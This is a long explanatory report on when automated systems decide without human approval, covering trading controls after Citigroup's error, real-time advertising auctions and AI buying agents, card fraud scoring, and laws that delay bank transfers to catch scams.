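The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking a colleague's work on a different screen. The trader expected the firm to hold about $1.1 billion more in shares than it had sold, but the screen showed that it had sold $800 million more than it held, and the amount was rising quickly. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. Human approval had been the weak point, but a person also stopped the order after looking at independent information.

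A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the entire sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm did not introduce it in London until 11 days after the error. Such a limit gives only partial protection, because $4 billion is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. Smaller errors, such as an order ten times too large, would still pass unless a person noticed them.

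People also have to keep the limits up to date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended sales of a share if its price had moved too far since the order began. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the error. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders. In another trading system, traders changed a limit on order value 985 times in about a year without the approval that Citigroup's own policy required.

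The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately. The mistaken order passed through several systems, and a test that followed an order through all of them could have exposed the gaps. The regulator had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018, as had the firm's own auditors.

### How well firms operate the controls now

Recent reviews suggest that most firms now have the basic limits but maintain and test them less reliably. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten firms it sampled had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many ran these controls on an internal server that blocked any order that broke a limit. Firms also introduced new algorithms slowly, and some began with small trial trades that staff examined closely.

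The weaknesses more closely resembled those at Knight. Some firms had no formal written procedure for installing new algorithms, and it was often unclear who was responsible for important steps. Others tested their algorithms under too few market conditions. In some firms, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms or the controls well enough to challenge the traders.

The review covered only ten firms and relied on documents, data requests and meetings, so it is better evidence that firms have controls than that the controls would work in an emergency. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, or formal assurances, that they would improve, and had made no further data requests since the review, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Such assurances deserve some caution, because Knight's chief executive had signed one less than five months before the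 firm's loss.

ESMA reached a less favourable conclusion about firms in the European Union. National regulators examined their controls in 2024, after Nordic share prices fell suddenly in 2022. Most firms had controls, but ESMA found their practices "often divergent and not always robust". In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA says that traders should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, or avoid it by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Traders should have to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. Several soft blocks at once should also alert the staff who monitor trading.

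These recommendations would have made Citigroup's error much harder to approve, but the briefing does not bind firms or national regulators (ESMA, 2026).

The briefing also warns that a firm may retrain or adjust an AI trading model many times, with each change seeming too small to need a new test. Together, these changes can alter how the model trades in ways nobody has tested. Knight's untested change in 2005 was a single step, but it went unnoticed for seven years because nobody used the code. A limit on total exposure is useful in both cases because it can stop the orders even if nobody knows why the software is sending them.

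## Real-time advertising auctions

Knight Capital's fault was too expensive to stay hidden for long. Advertisers' computers also buy without waiting for approval, but each purchase usually costs less than a cent, so bad purchases can continue for months before anyone adds them up.

### From page view to advertisement

Suppose someone opens a newspaper's recipe page on a phone, and the page has a space for an advertisement. As the page loads, it contacts an *ad exchange*, a company that auctions such spaces. The exchange sends a bid request to many bidders, mostly firms that buy for multiple advertisers. The request describes the space, the page, the phone and what the exchange knows about the person using it.

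Each bidder's computer works out which of its advertisers want this kind of user and page, and drops those whose advertisements the user has already seen too often. It then estimates what the space is worth, picks an advertisement and replies with a price, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A bidder with no interest sends an empty reply. The exchange accepts the highest bid and notifies the winner, and the phone fetches and displays the advertisement. Google, which runs one of the largest exchanges, says bidders receive and answer a request within about 100 milliseconds.

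The exchange does not wait for slow bidders. The usual format for these messages is *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016), published by IAB Tech Lab, a non-profit that writes technical standards for online advertising. Its *tmax* field gives the longest time, in milliseconds, that the exchange will wait for a bid. The limit includes the time the messages spend travelling over the internet, according to the field list published by Digital Turbine, another exchange.

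Google gives bidders between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds to respond, depending on the format and the type of auction, according to its *Testing and Releasing Your Application*. It excludes later bids, but a bid gains no advantage from arriving early, unlike a trader's order. To qualify for the ad spaces handled at a given location, a bidder may miss the deadline on at most 2% of requests, and Google automatically sends fewer requests to a bidder that often times out. Sending data over long distances takes so much of the available time that a bidder usually needs servers on both coasts to cover the United States.

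### How a bidder sets its price

The calculation starts from what a response is worth to the advertiser:

value of the space = probability of a response × value of the response

Suppose a hotel chain makes $100 from each booking. The bidder's model uses past clicks and bookings to predict that this user has a 0.2% chance of clicking on the hotel's advertisement, and that 2% of those who click will book. The space is worth 0.002 × 0.02 × $100, or $0.004. Advertisers usually quote prices per thousand displays, which makes this $4.

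The bid also depends on the auction's rules, which the bid request states. In a *second-price* auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The hotel should bid the full $0.004, because a lower bid could lose a profitable space and would never reduce the price the hotel pays. In a *first-price* auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidding the full value leaves no profit. The bidder instead looks for the bid *b* that gives the largest value of

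(v − b) × F(b)

where *v* is the value of the space and *F(b)* is the probability that the bid wins. Lowering a bid in this way is called *bid shading*. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $0.005, the best bid is half the value, or $0.002, and it wins 40% of the time.

Finally, the bidder has to make the budget last all day, which is called *budget pacing*. Suppose a million such spaces come up in a day. At $0.002 each, the hotel would win 400,000 of them and spend $800, but its budget is $512. The money would run out after 256,000 displays, with about a third of the day left. The hotel does better to bid less all day. If the bidder multiplies the value by 0.8 before shading it, the bid falls to $0.0016 and wins 32% of the auctions. The same $512 then buys 320,000 displays, and the hotel can expect about 13 bookings instead of 10. During the day, the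 software raises the multiplier if spending falls behind schedule and lowers it if spending runs ahead.

A person would add little to most of this calculation. The hotel gets one booking from every 25,000 displays, and nobody can tell by looking at a page whether the chance of a click is 0.2% or 0.3%. People are better at noticing when a page is a bad place for a hotel's advertisement.

### Why nobody reviews each space

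The deadline alone rules out a human reviewer, because even Google's longest limit, one second, is too short for anyone to read a page and judge it.

At actual prices, reviews would cost too much even without a deadline. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, regularly examines its members' spending. Its benchmark for the third quarter of 2026 covered 102 advertisers, who spent $175.5 million on 23.1 billion displays, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Each display cost an average of 0.76 cents. Reviewing each one for ten seconds, at $30 an hour, would have cost about $1.9 billion, eleven times what the advertisers spent, and taken roughly 130,000 full-time staff the whole quarter. These figures cover only the winning bids. Reviewing every bid in advance would take about three times as long if the advertisers won as often as the hotel.

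If an advertising space were worth $1,000, a human review would be affordable, but there would still not be enough time for one while the page loads. The seller would then have a good reason to offer the space days ahead instead of auctioning it in real time.

Advertisers, unlike the banks that approve card payments, can safely do nothing. If an advertiser doesn't bid, its advertisement doesn't appear and it pays nothing, and another space will come along within a fraction of a second. The bidding software can therefore skip any space on a doubtful website and add the site to a list for someone to review the next day. This is a form of selective referral, except that the person decides about the site rather than the individual space.

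### What people decide instead

People make most of their decisions before the auction. The advertiser's staff set the budget, describe the audience and approve the advertisements that the software will choose among. They can also give the bidder an *exclusion list* of websites to avoid, or an *inclusion list* of the only ones to use. On Google's exchange, buyers set such criteria in advance and receive only matching bid requests, according to Google's *Introduction to real-time bidding (RTB)*. Bidders can also submit advertisements to Google for verification and check whether it has approved them.

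While a campaign runs, staff can watch its spending and pause it. Afterwards, they can audit the results with *log-level data*, which record every display of an ad.

Many advertisers set the limits but did not check the results. In the survey for the ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), 39% of companies did not track how many websites a typical campaign used, and another 15% didn't know whether they did. Getting the data was also hard. Of the 67 companies interested in the study, only 21 got past the legal and other obstacles to obtaining their own records from the firms that handled their advertising.

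### What the audits found

Those 21 advertisers had spent $123 million on 35 billion displays, and their average campaign ran on 44,000 websites. In the part of the data that the ANA checked for *made-for-advertising* sites, such sites took 15% of the money and 21% of the displays. These sites buy visitors with clickbait links and crowd their pages with advertisements, to earn more from the advertisements than they paid for the visitors. Their share of each advertiser's spending ranged from 0.13% to 42%.

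Bidding software favoured these sites because they did well on the measures it used. Their advertisements were usually visible on the screen, their videos often played to the end with the sound off, and little of their traffic looked fraudulent. Advertising on them also cost 25% less than on other sites. But the ANA cites an estimate by Jounce Media, a research firm, that advertisements on them were at least 50% less likely to be credited with a sale. At that rate, the hotel would pay three-quarters of the usual price for at most half the usual bookings. A bidder that predicted bookings accurately would bid less on such sites, but one instructed to buy visible displays cheaply would buy more of them, so the goals people had set were partly at fault.

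A quick human check could also miss the problem if the reviewer typed in the site's address. Many of these sites removed their advertisements for visitors who did so, and filled the page with them only for those who arrived through a link.

The spending was worth investigating in total, though no single display was. The advertisers in the study spent nearly $6 million each on average, so the 15% that went to made-for-advertising sites comes to about $880,000 per advertiser. About 3,000 websites accounted for 86% of all the displays. At ten minutes per site, one person could review them all in 500 hours, at a cost of $15,000. Even if the review recovered only a tenth of the money going to made-for-advertising sites, it would save several times its cost.

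Two large companies found they could stop advertising on most websites without losing much. In 2017, JPMorgan Chase cut the number of sites it advertised on from 400,000 a month to between 5,000 and 10,000, and its results did not get worse. In 2018, General Motors found its advertisements on over 800,000 sites and apps, some questionable, although it already had exclusion lists. It tested inclusion lists of 15,000 and 4,000 and saw no harm to performance from either. The ANA recommends inclusion lists because new sites appear faster than anyone can exclude them.

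The ANA also estimated that advertisers worldwide could use $22 billion of their spending more efficiently. It extrapolated that figure from the results of 21 companies to an $88 billion market, so it is only a rough guide.

### The latest figures

By the third quarter of 2026, the advertisers in the ANA's benchmark had almost stopped buying from made-for-advertising sites. Digiday's figures show where each $100 went:

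| Use of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees and other charges by intermediaries | $28.50 |
| Displays whose quality nobody could measure | $19.10 |
| Displays that did not count as viewable | $8.90 |
| Made-for-advertising sites | $0.40 |
| Detected fraud | $0.10 |
| Displays that met every standard | $43.10 |

The fall from 15% to 0.4% slightly overstates the improvement, because internet-connected television, which has no made-for-advertising sites, now takes 41.6% of the spending. Without television, the share is about 0.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The companies had also volunteered to have their spending audited, so other advertisers may be doing worse. Some participants still put as much as 28.7% of their money into made-for-advertising sites in the second quarter of 2025, according to an earlier edition of Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

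Not all of the remaining $56.90 was wasted. Intermediaries do some useful work for their fees, and an advertisement that nobody can measure may still have persuaded someone. But the fraud figure is a minimum, because it includes only what the detection software caught.

Unsuitable placements take a small share of spending but are numerous. The ANA (2025) found that 99.1% of spending in the third quarter of 2025 went to places with a low risk of embarrassing the advertiser. If advertisements were distributed in the same way as spending, the other 0.9% would be nearly 160 million advertisements in three months. The ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) divided advertisers by how much of their money reached good displays. In the first quarter of 2026, the worse half had 2.5% of its advertising outside low-risk places, compared with 0.6% for the better half.

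There is good evidence that closer attention helps, though some of it comes from people with an interest in the result. Kimberly-Clark examined its records display by display and got 45.7% more good displays for each dollar, according to the ANA (2026). Digiday reports that General Motors revised its inclusion list for Chevrolet and recorded 30% more of the customer actions it wanted on its website. Both examples come from the ANA and Fiducia, the technology company that helps run the benchmark.

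It is less clear that advertisers should simply use fewer sites, since a short list does little good if nobody has chosen the sites carefully. In the first quarter of 2026, the better half of advertisers used about 33,000 websites and apps and the worse half about 67,000. By the third quarter the pattern had reversed, with the better half using about 63,000 and the worse half about 38,000.

### Advertising that people still negotiate

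Advertisers can avoid the auction by dealing directly with a publisher. Suppose a carmaker agrees to pay a newspaper $50,000 for five million displays on its home page next month. Staff on both sides can check the page, the advertisement and the price before they sign. If this takes 20 hours of staff time in total at $50 an hour, it costs $1,000, or 2% of the price. That is $0.0002 per display, because one approval covers all five million. Since the displays don't run until next month, waiting a day for a manager's signature does almost no harm.

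The carmaker gives up some precision in return. It has to commit before it knows who will visit the page. It also can't negotiate with thousands of small websites that each have only a few suitable readers, whereas auctions are good at finding those readers.

*Private marketplaces* combine the two methods. People agree on which buyers may take part and on what terms, and computers then bid for each space. These deals accounted for more than 60% of spending in the ANA's benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, and cost $7.77 per thousand displays, compared with $3.58 on the open market. But people can sign these deals without checking what they contain. In 2023, 14% of the money in private deals went to made-for-advertising sites, not much better than the 19% on the open market.

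### Software agents that buy advertising

Since late 2025, the advertising industry has been writing standards for AI agents that take part in buying and selling advertisements. The standards cover two kinds of work, only one of which takes decisions away from people.

IAB Tech Lab released its Agentic RTB Framework for public comment in November 2025. The framework lets one company run its software inside another's data centre, in a sealed package called a *container*. A bidder or data provider can then examine bid requests without exchanging messages over the internet. IAB Tech Lab's chief executive, Tony Katsur, told AdExchanger that this would replace the current arrangement, in which buyers' and sellers' systems contact each other from separate data centres. PPC Land reports that the framework also defines how an agent may change a bid request or bid as it passes through. It includes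 permissions and controls on each agent's purpose, according to Digiday, so people still set the limits in advance.

Speed is the main reason for this framework. IAB Tech Lab aims to cut delays by 80%, The Current reports. If that reduced a 100-millisecond exchange of messages to 20 milliseconds, a bidder could use the time saved to run a better model, though it would be too short for a human reviewer to use. The framework also gives bidders more information. In a trial by the property website Zillow, the containers gave its bidding software details about each page that ordinary bid requests leave out, according to PPC Land. Computers were already choosing these bids, so the framework removes hardly any human decisions.

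Another standard, AdCP, is more likely to do so. A group of companies introduced it in October 2025 for agents that buy and sell advertising, according to MediaPost's *Tech Lab Unveils Framework For Agentic Media Buying*. In February 2026, IAB Tech Lab announced a similar programme, the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols, which now includes the Agentic RTB Framework. IAB Tech Lab has set up separate groups to work on buyers' agents and sellers' agents. Such agents could take over work that people do before the auction, such as comparing publishers, negotiating terms and dividing the budget.

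Very little of that work is urgent. Staff usually plan a campaign over days or weeks, so an hour's wait for approval rarely matters, though it would for an agent moving money during a live football match. The likelier reason to use agents is to save on labour. If planning a $100,000 campaign takes 20 hours at $50 an hour, an agent could save most of that $1,000 labour cost.

The advertiser could take that saving and still have someone approve the finished plan. An hour of a manager's time would cost $50. If a bad plan wasted 15% of the budget, or $15,000, the check would pay for itself if it prevented one such mistake in every 300 campaigns. For a shop with a $500 campaign, the same mistake would cost only $75, so the manager would have to prevent it in two campaigns out of three to cover the cost of the check. Small advertisers therefore have the most to gain from leaving the whole job to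 an agent, but are the least able to afford an audit afterwards.

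## Blocking payment fraud

An advertiser that skips a doubtful ad space loses almost nothing, but a bank has no equally safe way to handle a doubtful payment. Approving it may send money to a thief, while refusing it may leave an honest customer unable to pay at the till. The bank's computer has to decide on a card payment in a fraction of a second. Online shops, however, have hours to review an order, and several governments have tried to slow down bank transfers so that someone has time to think about them.

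### From the card's data to a decision

The request that reaches the issuer contains the card number, the amount, the time, and codes for the shop, its country and its type of business. It also records whether the customer tapped the card, inserted it or typed its number into a website. A chip adds a one-off code that is very hard to forge. An online purchase may include the card's security code and a billing address, but a thief can steal those along with the number.

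A fraud model produces a risk score by comparing these details with the card's past use and with patterns in other people's payments. A $900 order from a foreign website at three in the morning is ordinary for some customers but suspicious for one who has only used the card at two supermarkets. Visa's *Risk Essentials*, a marketing page, claims that the company's model uses up to two years of an account's history and evaluates more than 500 attributes in about a millisecond. The issuer's rules then turn the score into an approval, a refusal or a request for more proof.

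Other companies make similar claims, though their times probably cover different parts of the process. Mastercard promises issuers a decision in under 125 milliseconds. It said a newer version of its system detected 20% more fraud on average in initial modelling, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says New AI Model Ups Fraud Detection by 20%*. Visa sells a separate score for attacks in which criminals test card details in bulk. Axios' *Minute by minute*, sponsored content about Visa, says this score takes 20 milliseconds and has cut false declines by 85%. Radar, the fraud system of the online payment processor Stripe, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*.

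The companies' figures for the fraud they stop deserve more suspicion. Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* says that Radar blocked $110 billion of fraud in 2025 and learns from over $1.9 trillion of payments a year. That would be almost 6% of those payments, although Stripe elsewhere estimates that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Criminals who fail often try again, and each blocked attempt may add to the total, so the $110 billion is probably much more than they would have stolen without Radar. Visa's claim to prevent $28 billion of fraud a year is just as hard to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

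When a score is borderline, the issuer can ask the customer for more proof. It can refuse a tap and have the terminal request a PIN. Online, the customer may have to approve the purchase in a banking app or enter a code from a text message. The online check usually comes before the shop requests authorisation, so the network's time limit doesn't apply and the customer can take a minute to respond. This restores a human approver at almost no cost in wages, and the cardholder normally knows whether the purchase is genuine.

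### Where to set the threshold

A bank can set its threshold in the same way as Horvitz's email program. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *F* the bank's loss if it approves a fraudulent payment, and *W* its loss if it wrongly refuses an honest one. Refusing is cheaper on average when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means when

p > W / (W + F)

In an invented example, a bank must decide whether to approve a $200 payment. If it approves a fraudulent payment, it loses the $200 and spends $20 handling the complaint, so F is $220. If it refuses an honest customer, it loses a $2 fee and runs a 5% risk that the customer switches to another card. A switch would cost the bank $160 in future profit, so the risk costs $8 on average and W is $10. The bank should therefore refuse payments with a fraud risk above 10/230, or about 4.3%. Just above that threshold, it refuses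 about 22 honest customers for every fraud it stops.

The result depends heavily on the guess about customers who leave. If the bank ignored them, W would be only $2, and it would refuse any payment with more than a 0.9% chance of fraud. The result also depends on who bears the loss from fraud. In many online purchases this is the shop, unless the customer has passed an extra check by the bank. If the bank lost only the $20 of paperwork on each fraud, its threshold would rise to 33%, and it would approve many payments that caused the shop large losses.

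The bank can also ask the customer for more proof. Suppose this stops 90% of fraud but makes a tenth of honest customers give up, and each of them costs the bank the same $10 as a refusal. The request then costs $1 on average if the customer is honest and $22 if the payment is fraudulent. Asking is better than approving once the risk of fraud exceeds about 0.5%, and better than refusing until the risk reaches about 29%, so the bank refuses far fewer people outright. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the check stops 90% of fraud, and fraudsters have learned to ring customers and talk them into reading out their security codes.

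### Honest customers whom banks refuse

Stripe says that Radar wrongly blocks only 0.1% of legitimate payments, but fraud is about as rare. In a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent, and Radar would block about 1,000 legitimate ones. Even if it caught every fraud, half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. This doesn't make Radar a bad system, because in the $200 example a bank would be right to refuse many more than one honest customer for each fraud it stopped, as long as it counted the losses correctly.

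Online merchants report much higher rates. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* is based on a survey of 1,278 merchants in 37 countries, conducted in November and December 2025. About 65% said false positives made up 2% to 10% of their orders, mostly towards the lower end. The merchants also reported that 3.5% of orders were fraudulent, up from 3.0% a year earlier and about 35 times Stripe's figure. The survey averages across merchants, so a small shop with a serious fraud problem may count as much as a huge one with almost none. Merchants may also include kinds of abuse that Stripe leaves out, such as false refund claims.

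A more basic difficulty is that merchants are partly guessing how many honest payments are refused. When a bank or shop approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder complains, which reveals the mistake, but a customer whose honest payment is refused usually pays another way or goes elsewhere, and nobody records an error. Overall approval rates, such as the 96.3% average that Visa advertises for one of its processing services, don't help much because banks also refuse payments when an account is empty or a card has expired. A bank could measure its false positives by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse and waiting to see which customers complain, though it would have to accept some extra fraud.

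The best-known estimate of the total cost of false declines is an old one from the research firm Javelin. American Banker's *Mastercard's AI learns to avoid false security flags on the fly* reports that Mastercard cited Javelin's figures of about $118 billion a year in American false declines and $9 billion in card fraud. The comparison is misleading if, as seems likely, the first figure is the full value of the refused purchases. A shop that loses a $100 sale with a $10 profit is $10 worse off, and it loses nothing if the customer pays with another card. If shops made 10% on these sales and half the customers bought anyway, the loss would be about $6 billion, which is less than the $9 billion in fraud. This leaves out customers' embarrassment and any who changed banks.

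### Why shops can still review orders by hand

An online shop has time to check an order because authorisation and delivery are separate steps. When the issuer approves a payment, it reserves the money on the customer's account, and the shop normally collects it when the goods leave. In the hours before then, an employee can compare the addresses, look at earlier orders or ring the customer, and cancel a suspicious order before the shop loses anything.

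The merchants in Visa's survey screened an average of 21% of orders by hand and declined 18% of those, so they refused almost 4% of all orders after a manual check.

Suppose 100 such orders are worth $100 each, with a profit of $10 on each honest sale and a loss of $100 on each fraud. If a review takes five minutes at $30 an hour, checking them all costs $250. If the employee refuses 18 orders and at least four of those are fraudulent, reviewing is more profitable than shipping everything. For $20 orders with a $2 profit, a $20 loss on each fraud and the same review time, more than 13 of the 18 would have to be fraudulent. A shop that sells cheap goods therefore has much less reason to employ reviewers, even if it has plenty of time to check orders before shipping them.

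Manual review is also declining. Merchants checked 25% of orders by hand in 2024, and the share they screen by computer has since risen from 51% to 54%. Part of this change may come from the latest survey's larger share of European and Latin American merchants, but cost also appears to be pushing reviewers out. The share of merchants whose first priority in managing fraud is to cut operating costs has risen from 10% to 29% since 2024. About 52% expect to spend the same or less on fraud staff over the next two years, even though a similar share say the work is taking more of their time.

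Delivery time does matter to shops that sell downloads or video game codes. They deliver at once, and a customer who has to wait an hour for a game may buy it somewhere else. Members of the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association that helped produce the survey, are more likely than other large merchants to sell digital goods. They screen 83% of orders by computer, compared with 52% for the others, and report less fraud and fewer false positives. Only 69 members took part, and they may have better data and more experienced staff, so their results don't prove that computers review orders better than people do. But the results give shops little reason to see a lot of manual checking as a sign of good control.

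### Transfers the customer was tricked into making

Bank transfers are harder to protect than card payments. A cardholder can usually dispute a purchase and recover the money through the card network. According to the Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard. With an instant transfer, the recipient can have the money within seconds and move it through several accounts before the sender suspects fraud.

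Fraudsters often trick the real account holder into sending the money. For example, a caller claiming to be from the bank's security team might persuade a customer to move savings to a "safe" account. This is called *authorised push payment* fraud. A PIN or fingerprint doesn't prevent it, because it confirms only that the right person is making the payment. The model has to detect whether that person has been deceived, and the evidence may be in a phone call the bank can't hear.

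The RBI says that criminals now rarely take over accounts in India, and that most payment frauds are of this authorised kind. Reports of digital payment fraud to the national cybercrime portal rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and the reported losses rose from 5.5 billion rupees to 229 billion. Some of the rise may reflect wider use of the portal, and the losses barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Still, the average loss per report in 2025 was about 82,000 rupees, which is a lot of money for most Indian households.

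Britain has put most of this loss on the banks. Since October 2024, they have generally had to reimburse victims of authorised fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The rule raises F in the threshold. A bank that once lost little when a customer sent money to a fraudster now has a reason to interrupt the payment, if it has enough time to investigate.

### Ten seconds to decide

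Banks in the European Union have very little time to check an instant payment for fraud. Under the Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, an instant transfer in euros must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to accept such transfers since January 2025 and to offer them since October 2025, at no higher price than ordinary transfers.

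Ten seconds is long enough for an employee to press a button, but not to ring the customer or look into the recipient. The bank's computer can still refuse an order that looks fraudulent. But it can't hold an instant payment while someone investigates, so it has to either approve or refuse every doubtful one.

Parliament and the member states dealt with part of this problem by moving checks out of the ten seconds, which start only after the customer authorises a transfer. Before then, the bank must check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the customer if it doesn't. The same law changed how banks check for people under EU sanctions. Many banks used to compare the names on each payment with the sanctions lists, and sometimes stopped a payment because an innocent customer had a similar name. For instant transfers, they must now check their own customers against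 the EU lists at least once a day, and may not repeat that check during the payment. A match can therefore go to an employee who has hours to resolve it.

This method works for sanctions because a customer's status rarely changes within a day. It is less useful against deception, since a fraudulent caller may have begun deceiving the victim only ten minutes before the transfer. The regulation also requires banks to let customers set a maximum for their instant payments in advance, which gives them some protection.

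Legislation puts pressure on human review in this market. Customers like fast payments, and banks might have sped them up anyway, but a bank could not legally compete by offering a careful two-hour check on every instant transfer. Customers can still choose an ordinary transfer, which can normally take until the end of the next business day.

### Laws that give the time back

Britain lets banks delay a payment to investigate suspected fraud. The Regulatory Policy Committee explains that British law normally requires the money to arrive by the end of the next business day. The banks' shared payment system completes most transfers within seconds, which is faster than the law requires. Since 30 October 2024, a bank that suspects fraud may take up to 72 hours more, according to DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024).

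To delay a payment, a bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer is committing fraud. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says this requires objective facts, and that an unusual payment is only a reason to start asking questions. The bank must tell the payer about the delay, and may use the time only to find out whether to go ahead, for instance by contacting the payer or the police. It can also try to talk the payer out of the payment. Firms asked the FCA to confirm this because a payer who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another bank if the first one refuses.

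Suppose a bank thinks there is a 20% chance that a £5,000 transfer is fraudulent. It can hold the payment and call the customer, which costs £25 and would stop three frauds out of four. The hold saves an average of £750 before the cost of the call, so it is worthwhile unless the delay costs an honest payer more than about £900. If the chance of fraud were only 1%, the hold would save £37.50 and would not be worthwhile if the delay cost an honest payer more than about £13. The requirement for real grounds therefore protects honest payers from many holds that would do more harm than good.

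These payers bear most of the remaining cost. The bank must refund interest and charges that result directly from a delay, such as a late fee on a credit card. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as the profit on an investment that the customer couldn't make in time. Some firms also told the FCA that shops taking payment by bank transfer may assume a delayed payment has failed and keep the goods, only for the money to arrive days later.

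Singapore delays some transfers even when nothing about them looks suspicious. According to the RBI, its banks impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important login details or first sends money to a new recipient, during which the bank may limit or suspend outgoing payments. Since October 2025, the major banks have also held or blocked transfers that would remove more than half the money within a day from an account holding at least 50,000 Singapore dollars. And since July 2025, the police have been able to order banks to restrict a likely victim's account, initially for 30 days, if the victim refuses to stop paying. A police officer therefore decides the most difficult cases, in which the customer has heard the warning and doesn't believe it.

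In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India suggested a much broader delay, in which transfers of 10,000 rupees or more would wait an hour and the payer could cancel during that time. The delay was meant to relieve the pressure on victims, since fraudsters depend on rushing them. It would have exempted payments to merchants, and customers could have waived it for a particular recipient or an urgent transfer. Transfers above 10,000 rupees made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost.

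The RBI's shares and its totals for 2025 together imply an average loss of about 180,000 rupees per fraud above the limit. If one transfer in 5,000 above the limit were fraudulent and the delay stopped a quarter of those frauds (both rates are invented), it would save about 9 rupees, or roughly ten American cents, per transfer. The policy would then be worthwhile only if an hour's wait were nearly painless, costing the average payer less than that. Most people wouldn't notice an hour, but someone paying a hospital deposit would. The exemption for urgent transfers solves that problem, but the RBI acknowledged that a fraudster can tell the victim to use it.

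The RBI dropped the one-hour delay from the draft rules it published on 23 November 2026 (Panda, 2026, *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*). The draft would instead let customers set their own limits, disable payment channels, and use a "stop switch" to block all new outgoing payments at once. The rules would apply from 1 July 2027, according to Mint's *RBI proposes new rules to protect bank accounts from fraud*.

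The draft also includes a true approval step. A customer could nominate a trusted adult to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. If that person didn't approve within an hour, the bank would cancel the transfer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Unlike with a card payment, the money wouldn't move if nobody responded. The trusted person is also less likely to be under the fraudster's influence. But a legitimate transfer would also lapse if the approver missed the request while asleep or at work. The arrangement would be voluntary and would not cover UPI, India's popular system for instant payments by phone, so a fraudster could ask for the money that way.

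Australia has relied more on the banks' judgement. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, will require banks, telephone companies and online platforms to take reasonable steps against scams once the government brings their sectors under it. It also protects firms from being sued for actions they take in good faith to disrupt a suspected scam, for up to 28 days while they investigate. This makes a bank less exposed to lawsuits if it blocks a legitimate payment by mistake, but the customer still bears any resulting loss.

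In November 2025, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed on the outline of a new Payment Services Regulation. It would make banks liable for more losses, including those of customers tricked by someone posing as their bank. Unless banks had extra time to check doubtful instant transfers, their easiest way to avoid these losses would be to refuse more of those transfers.

| Measure | What triggers it | Length | Main cost to honest payers |
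|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, since October 2024 | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by a third party | Up to 72 extra hours | Missed opportunities, which the bank need not refund |
| Singapore, cooling-off | New device, reset login details or new recipient | At least 12 hours | A wait for everyone who changes phones |
| Singapore, since October 2025 | More than half of a large balance leaving within a day | About 24 hours, or until further checks | Delays to large purchases |
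| India, proposed in April 2026 and later dropped | Any non-exempt transfer of 10,000 rupees or more | 1 hour | A short wait on many ordinary transfers |
| India, draft of November 2026 | Transfer above the customer's own limit | Up to 1 hour, then cancellation | Lapsed transfers if the trusted person doesn't answer |

The amount of fraud these delays prevent is hard to measure. National fraud losses also depend on reimbursement rules, warnings and how fraudsters adapt. A bank's count of cancelled transfers includes legitimate payments that customers gave up on, and some victims who cancelled then paid by another route. The share of fraud above India's 10,000-rupee limit shows only how much of the money the delay could have applied to. A bank could learn more by delaying a random half of the transfers that fall just below its threshold for suspicion and comparing fraud losses between the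 two halves.

Still, these delays last for hours, which gives a customer time to ring a relative, while speed bumps on stock exchanges are too short for that. Honest payers also don't usually miss out by waiting. The seller of a used car might prefer a buyer who can pay at once, but most people who are owed money will still accept it tomorrow.

### What European law requires of automated refusals

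The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on AI systems it classes as high-risk. This class includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but expressly excludes those that detect financial fraud. A bank's model for refusing loans therefore faces requirements that its model for blocking payments generally doesn't, although both can wrongly reject an honest customer.

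The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the customer can still insist on a human review, give their side and contest the decision.

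Freezing the account that receives someone's salary is probably significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but refusing a single purchase probably isn't, since the customer can usually pay another way. Many cases in between are unclear, such as refusing the only card a traveller has at a hotel late at night.

It is also unclear who makes the decision to refuse a payment. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If an issuer almost always refuses payments above a certain fraud score, the same reasoning might apply to the card network that calculates the score. But the case concerned loans, and a court might treat payments differently.

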